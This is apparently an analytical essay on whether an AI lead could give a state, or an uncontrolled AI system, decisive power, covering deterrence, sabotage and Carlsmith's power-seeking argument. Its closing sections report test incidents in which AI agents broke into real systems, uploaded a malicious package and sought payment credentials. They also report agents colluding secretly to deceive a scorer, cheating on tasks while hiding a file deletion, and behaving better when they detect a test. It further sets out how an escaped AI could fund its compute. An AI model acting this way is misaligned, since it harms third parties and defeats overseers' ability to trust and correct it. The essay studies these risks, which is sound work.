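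*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to Thorstad and other critics by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version is supported by better arguments and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad leaves room for something similar, since he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He argues against growth by many orders of magnitude. A state might need much less than that to get ahead of one rival, and even five years of ordinary AI progress makes a large difference. In 2021 the best chatbots could barely hold a conversation, and in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against a machine that surpasses people as far as people surpass mice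 than against a dangerous lead.

### Whether research is speeding up

AI already does much of the work at the leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported in DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before Anthropic introduced its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses on his weblog shows that the cost of the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise, in late July, began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had the company's best AI research assistant for some weeks before outsiders could use it.

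In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If those changes took as long as before and the other 12 per cent took no time at all, the work would go only about 14 per cent faster. The real gain in coding is probably larger, because AI also helps people work faster, but the remaining human work still limits it.

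A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him describing recursive self-improvement as "a major factor" in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, beginning on 30 September. Both statements may be true, since the practice can help without changing the long-run trend, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining product launches in an interview, but it came out before three of the four models were released.

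The best evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to the end of 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, would suggest that the decline should slow.

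The seven here and the ten in the worked example measure different things, although they are close. Loss can fall seven times faster without research moving seven times faster or models becoming useful seven times faster. Ord gives a similar warning about chess programs, whose progress looks linear on the usual rating scale but exponential when measured by the odds of winning. The figures also come from one company's models predicting its own code. OpenAI's own *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that people were still responsible for much of the progress in 2026.

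The bottleneck objection depends partly on how well AI models choose experiments, because a researcher who chooses better ones gets more out of scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by having AI models and 24 recruited experts design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would rise sixteenfold in a year, but the trend probably cannot continue for long, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments. Eight tasks are also a small sample of what a laboratory does. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a shortage of chips will keep automated research slow.

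Even a real acceleration in AI research would not by itself produce a decisive lead. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all using AI for much of their coding, so none had this advantage to itself. Chinese companies also have capable coding agents. The leader would need its rivals to go a long time without a comparable automated researcher, and they have several ways to get one.

### Copying, stealing and downloading

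Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up with it. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so the leader needs more of both for each improvement, whereas the follower can learn from what the leader has already built. One way is distillation, in which the follower sends the leader's stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower can buy access to the leader's model like any other customer, so it doesn't need to break into the leader's systems.

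On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

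If the American official is right, the United States could widen its lead by cutting off access to American models, because a follower cannot distil a model it cannot query. A company could keep its best model for internal research, but it would lose the income that pays for its chips, and domestic competitors would try to take its customers. A government that wanted to preserve a national lead this way would have to restrain all its leading companies at once.

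Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model, including any ability to do AI research. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, so a thief could carry them out on a portable drive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would hold off a powerful state's best efforts. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five in a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may also help companies defend themselves, and nobody knows yet whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

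A state that stole the leader's automated AI researcher would still need chips to run it. In Ord's model, research speed depends on the quality of the AI and on computing power raised to the power λ. With λ at 0.6, a state with the stolen AI but only 7 per cent of the leader's computing power would do research at about a fifth of the leader's speed. If the AI let the leader work at ten times the normal pace, the other state would work at about twice the normal pace. The stolen copy would also go out of date quickly, because the leader would make ten months' normal progress in one month. Theft could bring China close to the leader for a while, but to stay there it would have to steal again or get more chips. Even a perfect copy would do little to help North Korea compete.

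Open weights limit how far the leader can get ahead. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). On Amazon's own coding test, its open-weight model Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks, against 85 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). The companies behind such models can stop publishing them at any time, and a government that thought it was winning would probably make them stop. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so China has helped its rivals more than a state seeking secret dominance would.

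None of these methods is reliable against a leader that moves fast enough and keeps its secrets. If its research ran ten times as fast for six months, a follower that needed several months to copy each model would fall steadily further behind. The leader would have to protect its weights, hide its methods, deny its rivals chips and avoid sabotage, while keeping control of systems that changed faster than its staff could study them. The United States has the best chance of doing this because it already has the strongest models and the most computing power. China would probably need many more chips first.

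### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American company, briefly had something like a monopoly. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the weakness in HAWK, and restricted access because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software before others had similar tools.

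Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. An attacker can only exploit flaws that someone has found, but these include known flaws that system owners have not yet repaired.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything the selected organisations had. Exclusive access had lasted about two months.

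This case is weaker evidence for short leads than it seems, because the monopoly ended when Anthropic chose to sell the model, not when a rival caught up. If the rest of the field had followed the trend, the company could have kept its lead in exploiting flaws for about seven months. A government with the same model might have kept it secret for all of that time, since it would have had no customers waiting. The US government did not own the model or decide when to release it, so to turn a lead like this into a national one, it would have had to take control of the model or persuade Anthropic to lend it.

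## Whether a lead in AI could be turned into power over other states

A state with far better AI than its rivals could design better weapons, plan better attacks and run a more productive economy. To dominate those rivals, it would have to build and use what its AI had designed before they found a way to counter it, and its most important rivals would have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader could subdue its adversaries without disabling their nuclear deterrents, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could disable those too and its rivals' fate would depend on its goodwill.

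Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a lead in AI to give its holder a strategic monopoly. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series Situational Awareness, he imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

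The 1991 Gulf War shows what a long technological lead can do on a battlefield. But the coalition's armies had spent years buying their weapons and training with them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter them. The coalition also stopped well short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

### Disabling cyberattacks

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a statement from the American research organisation RAND, asks what Washington would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million first-rate programmers. Mitre thinks such a capability might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike". The attacker would have to:

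1. find flaws in the networks that run the enemy's forces, power and communications;
2. break into those networks, including any with no internet connection, and stay unnoticed;
3. attack them all at once, because the first failure would warn the defenders;
4. use the confusion to destroy or seize something important before the victim recovered.

AI would help most with finding the flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers could switch thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Much infrastructure also runs on old software that its operators cannot easily update.

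A lead in AI would be hardest to turn into power over a state with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that an attack on command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves or overthrow the government. Nuclear forces already keep much of their equipment off outside networks and could isolate more of it. They could also protect launch orders with printed tables of random codes, which give a codebreaker no pattern to find.

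Keeping computers off the internet does not fully protect them. The Stuxnet worm reached offline computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant on removable drives. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them.

Fearon adds that when both sides have hacked each other, neither can be sure that its own weapons will work, which may make both more cautious. But he warns that a state that could clear every intruder from its own systems while disabling its enemy's would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

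### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack. To take that ability away with what strategists call a disarming first strike, an attacker would have to find nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons, track those that move, hit them at almost the same time and prevent any that survive from being used effectively.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make a disarming first strike on a nuclear power possible. Better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines to sabotage missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also takes the possibility seriously and points out that such a strike, if successful, could start and end a great-power war within hours.

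The attacker's success would have to be almost complete. If the victim has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, the overall chance rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten that the attacker loses a city. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one wrong assumption about where launchers are hidden could leave dozens of them intact.

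According to Fearon, an attacker could not know these percentages. Thousands of sensors, missiles and decisions would have to work together on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. AI might improve simulations of the operation, but people would have no good way to tell whether it had.

The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as building decoys and keeping bombers in the air. If a commander chooses a hiding place by tossing a coin in private, the other side's AI cannot predict the choice. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put them in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. States could also hide weapons on the seabed, in space or inside the attacker's own country.

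Fearon cites RAND researcher Edward Geist's stronger claim that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. Such arguments deserve less confidence now that AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had used to show that problems were hard. Missing information is a more reliable obstacle, because no algorithm can find a submarine if the sensors have picked up no trace of it.

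Countermeasures protect a country only if it adopts them in time. A new class of missile submarine takes many years to build, so a government relying on one could be exposed for most of a decade. A government can disperse launchers and put bombers in the air within hours or days. The attacker would also need time to manufacture and place its sensors and drones without alarming anyone.

Some writers doubt that people can judge what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we allow for any ability the laws of physics permit, we can imagine endless threats and plan for none of them. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the main problem. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to call a disarming strike impossible,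 but it does not justify Aschenbrenner's confidence that one would work.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani conclude, much as Fearon does, that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They still think the question is crucial. Rodriguez summarises them as saying that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could make one state unrivalled in its ability to threaten and dominate others.

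### Missile defence and new weapons of mass destruction

A leading state that could not destroy its rivals' missiles before launch might try to shoot them down. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He points to an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which the defenders reportedly intercepted. Israel could withstand the other 1 per cent because they carried conventional explosives. If 1,000 nuclear warheads were intercepted at the same rate, ten would get through.

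Firing many interceptors at each warhead would help. If twenty interceptors each had an even, independent chance of hitting, there would be only about one chance in a million that all of them missed. But the chances probably wouldn't be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others. Fearon adds that the enemy could use hypersonic missiles, which change course unpredictably, or avoid the shield by smuggling a bomb into a port. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A shield would also take years to build and test, and rivals would see much of the work.

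New weapons of mass destruction would give the state leading in AI less power over its rivals than their destructiveness suggests. Aschenbrenner mentions weapons a thousand times as destructive as today's, and diseases designed to spare one side. But the United States, Russia and China can already destroy each other's cities, so more destructive weapons would add little unless they also stopped the victim from striking back. A disease could spread to the attacker's own population. Fearon suspects that human genetic variation would make it hard to design a disease that targets a particular people, though he does not rule it out.

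Weaker states and terrorists could gain more, because they lack such weapons today. Fearon expects this to be the greater danger, and Aschenbrenner worries that North Korea could use stolen AI to improve its biological weapons. If that happened, the state leading in AI would be less dominant, because more enemies could do it terrible harm.

### Drones, factories and slow-moving armies

Autonomous weapons could be useful without threatening nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones overwhelming any conventional army. An AI system might design an excellent drone in days, but the leading state would still need raw materials, factories, repair crews, and commanders who knew how to use it.

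Past technologies went through these stages slowly. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies, which spread through almost every industry, change armies broadly but late, and that the gains go mainly to countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Their main case is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories. It took about two more decades to reach half, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit.

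Military procurement can be slow too. The United States chose the builder of its F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Simple weapons can reach the front much faster. Ukraine had only a small drone industry when Russia invaded in 2022, but its government says the country made more than two million drones in 2024.

AI could shorten these delays by designing the factories and reorganising the work, and robots could build more robots. If output doubled every six months, a country that started two years early would make 16 times as much as a follower with the same initial capacity. But going from 10,000 drones a month to 10 million would still take five years. The United States, which leads in AI, would also be competing with China's much larger manufacturing industry.

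Fearon thinks people would cause many of the remaining delays. A new weapon requires thousands of decisions by officials, officers and companies who want different things and do not share everything they know, and a brilliant plan would not remove those disagreements. He also expects better drones to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. Drones have helped Ukraine slow the Russian army, although they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

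### An economy that outgrows the rest

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make economies grow by tens of per cent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after a decade. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend more on AI chips and less on population, because AI agents can do the work of skilled employees.

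In the past, a country with ten times its rival's economy could usually build a much larger army and win. Nuclear weapons have weakened this link between economic size and military victory. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and about 2 per cent of China's population. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade and has not been able to make the Kim family give up its nuclear weapons.

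Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, with each government bidding by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one when its survival is at stake.

### Coercion short of war

The auction also shows on which issues an AI leader could coerce other states. Few governments would risk nuclear war over a trade rule, a disputed island or another country's election. Coercion over such matters requires far less than a disarming strike. The leader has to be able to inflict some harm or withhold some benefit, and complying has to be less damaging to the target than resisting. Coercion can also work when the first attack only partly succeeds, since disabling half of a country's power stations would make the threat of further attacks believable.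 By contrast, a disarming strike that destroyed only half of a country's nuclear missiles would be a catastrophic mistake, because the country could retaliate with the rest.

A nuclear arsenal gives little protection against economic pressure. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare-earth metals, which American industry needs for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States, despite its larger nuclear arsenal, had agreed to lower some tariffs, and China suspended the controls for a year. A country that controlled the best AI could similarly threaten to cut off access to it.

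Most democracies have no nuclear weapons of their own, so Fearon's argument applies to them only if an ally will take risks on their behalf. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power cares less about. One of his examples is China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States would then have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept for an island nearly 8,000 miles from Washington, while China might care more about the outcome. A lead in AI could therefore let a state end a democracy's independence, even if the lead fell well short of giving that state world domination.

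### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals might not wait for the leader to convert its advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that looks likely to give one state a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have led to the ruin of both. Their escalation ladder has five steps:

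1. Espionage: spies break into developers' phones and messages to learn what they are building.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the model's weights, or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developer may not realise why the model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattack: hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
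4. Physical attack: missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities: the rival attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Rivals would have a motive to act against the leader's AI project, since the leader might use a superintelligence to subjugate them or might lose control of one that then killed them. A government that expected rivals to disable its project before completion would have little reason to begin. It could not defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and building underground would take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

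Other states can stop a bid for dominance only if they recognise it in time. A nuclear test shakes the ground, but a laboratory's move from AI-assisted to fully automated research produces no comparable signal. Google DeepMind's own accounts in autumn 2026 gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up its work, so a foreign spy could easily misjudge the speed-up. A data centre might also run an ordinary chatbot one week and train a dangerous model the next. If the red line is unclear, one side could cross it by accident, or the other could attack a harmless project.

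The leader could also make itself harder to sabotage by spreading its work over many sites and keeping copies of its models. Destroying one data centre would then delay the work, probably by less each year if AI keeps needing fewer chips for the same results. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, but sabotage has to work before the leader finishes developing its AI, so saboteurs who fail once at the critical moment may not get another chance.

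The steps most likely to stop a rival's AI project are also the most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Covert sabotage is more plausible because the attacker can deny it, but it may not do enough damage. Threatening to retaliate in kind would not deter sabotage, because a state that is losing the race has less to lose. Karl Mueller, who contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares this to a chess player willing to trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

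IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that such deterrence depends on China expecting the Communist Party to fall, or China to cease to be a great power, if the United States alone had superintelligence. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may not expect this. They might plan to let the Americans go first, then steal the results and put them to better use, in which case sabotage would spoil their own plans. They might also doubt that Washington could control what a private company had built. Fearon's argument suggests another reason to hold back from sabotage, because a country whose nuclear deterrent will survive can tolerate coming second. MAIM therefore looks more likely to slow a race through hidden sabotage than to produce a stable stalemate.

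### Fear of an advantage that may not exist

Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe about their rivals' weapons, and they can be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because its leaders believed Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and a revived nuclear programme, neither of which existed. Patell and Guest warn of a similar mistake about AI. They doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, but think a government that feared for its country's survival might still start a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It might also blame the American government for a private company's progress. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

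Invading Iraq was much less risky than attacking China or the United States would be, because Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they let China test its first bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues add that many politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely for now. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. Japan attacked the much stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning the same way about AGI.

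War could also begin without a deliberate plan. Fearon thinks a calculated nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Measures against a supposed AI advantage could make such a crisis worse. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to help ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state falling behind might be tempted to automate its launch decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more generally that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk governments will take when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

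Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, they expect grave danger whoever wins. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how to reduce that danger. Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous. Brundage thinks speed would make governments and companies careless. Openness would help if it showed that a feared weapon did not exist, but it could also confirm that a rival was pulling ahead.

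The leading state could promise not to use its AI to conquer anyone, but Patell and Guest see two difficulties. A penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its word today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. And even if a rival trusted the president who made the promise, it would also have to trust every later president.

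## Whether an AI system beyond human control could gain the advantage itself

A government that hopes to dominate its rivals through AI assumes that it can control its AI systems. If it cannot, one of those systems might gain the advantage instead. That system might be better than any government at planning and research, but it would start with no territory, army or bank account, and it would run on computers that other people own and can switch off.

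### Four meanings of "uncontrolled"

People call an AI system "rogue" or "out of control" in four quite different situations:

- It is misaligned. A chatbot that learned to earn high ratings may flatter customers instead of helping them, but the company can retrain it or switch it off.
- It misbehaves in a single task. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests may simply delete the tests. The misbehaviour ends when the task does.
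- It escapes control for a time. It acts outside its limits, and its operators do not notice or cannot stop it until later. Computer worms have spread for days in this way before anyone contained them.
- Nobody can control it any longer. People know what it is doing and try to correct, restrain or shut it down, but they fail.

The scenario requires a system that nobody can control any longer, because an advantage that the developer can end by cutting the power belongs to the developer. How a system behaves is also not necessarily evidence of whether people can control it. A system can cheat constantly and still be easy to switch off, while a badly misaligned one might behave perfectly until it had the means to resist shutdown.

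### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for worrying about such systems into six premises. They rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any purpose. A system that aims to cure a disease can do more with extra computers and money, and it can do nothing once somebody switches it off. It may therefore seek power even though nobody gave it that goal. Carlsmith contrasts such a system, which might actively resist attempts to stop it, with radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

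The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to hold by 2070, assuming that the ones before it held:

| Premise | Estimate | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
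| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous harm, on the scale of a trillion dollars. | 65% | 14% |
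| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the total of about 5 per cent highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

AI has improved so much since 2021 that the first two premises now look close to certain. Treating them as certain, and leaving the other figures alone, would raise the total to about 10 per cent. Premises 3, 4 and 5, which nobody has found a way to measure, affect the total much more. A pessimist who gave them 80, 90 and 80 per cent would get a total of 55 per cent, while an optimist who gave each of them 10 per cent would get about one in a thousand.

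Carlsmith is cautious about the popular argument that cleverer machines would control the fate of humans, just as humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. People can also shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no influence on human evolution.

The fifth premise does not require any single system to have a decisive advantage, since many systems could each take some power until people had none left. On Carlsmith's original figures, the chance that one AI system comes to dominate everyone by 2070 is therefore at most 5.4 per cent, and probably lower.

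### Break-ins during tests

Several AI systems broke into real companies' computers during tests in 2026. Anthropic published the most detailed account in September, an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker searches a target computer for a hidden piece of text. They were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

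Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which people install most software written in Python. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

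The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this. By September the company had concluded that the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. New copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Researchers also reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

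Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. An internal research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped only by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

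Anthropic found that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic was judging its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. Its findings also cover only these four incidents. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that, in a separate British government test, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online and showed much clearer signs of deception.

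OpenAI's agents have also cooperated without permission. In July, agents taking a hacking test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test.

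### Cheating, and noticing a test

Cheating is far more common than breaking into companies. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

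OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gaps this wide suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The exact figures are less certain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

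A system's cheating rate is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance of gaining power, but the two may be connected. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, and the model then misbehaved in more serious ways.

Low rates are also less reassuring if models can detect when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice describes a tentative experiment with one test task. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model detects when it is being evaluated.

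Volkswagen deliberately used this kind of trick. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. The cars passed their tests for years before American regulators revealed the software in 2015. Regulators could find out how much the cars polluted in normal use by measuring exhaust on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power and see what it does.

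### How far this is from a bid for power

Mythos 5's search for money supports part of Carlsmith's argument. Nobody had told the model to acquire money, but it tried to because money would have helped with its task. However, it sought only enough for a phone number. A system seeking power would need an aim that outlasted the exercise, copies of itself that its developers could not reach, and some way to withstand efforts to stop it. Anthropic describes none of these in its four cases. The break-ins were temporary escapes from control, and Gray Swan's cases are misbehaviour in single tasks.

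An escaped system would first need computers to run on. A trillion-parameter model, which takes up about a terabyte, needs at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. If renting a chip costs three dollars an hour, one copy costs about $580 a day and a thousand copies about $580,000. Criminals can obtain that much, since the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from Bybit would pay for a thousand copies for about seven years. The system would have to spend the money without alerting the police or the companies that rent out the chips. Even then, its former developer could probably run far more copies of a system that still obeyed.

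Physical force would be harder to get. Offline launch systems and printed codes would obstruct an AI system as much as a hostile state. The system would also depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so it could not destroy human society without endangering itself until robots could do that work. Deterrence would work differently too, because an AI system has no cities to lose, and governments could threaten the data centres it ran on only if they knew which ones it was using.

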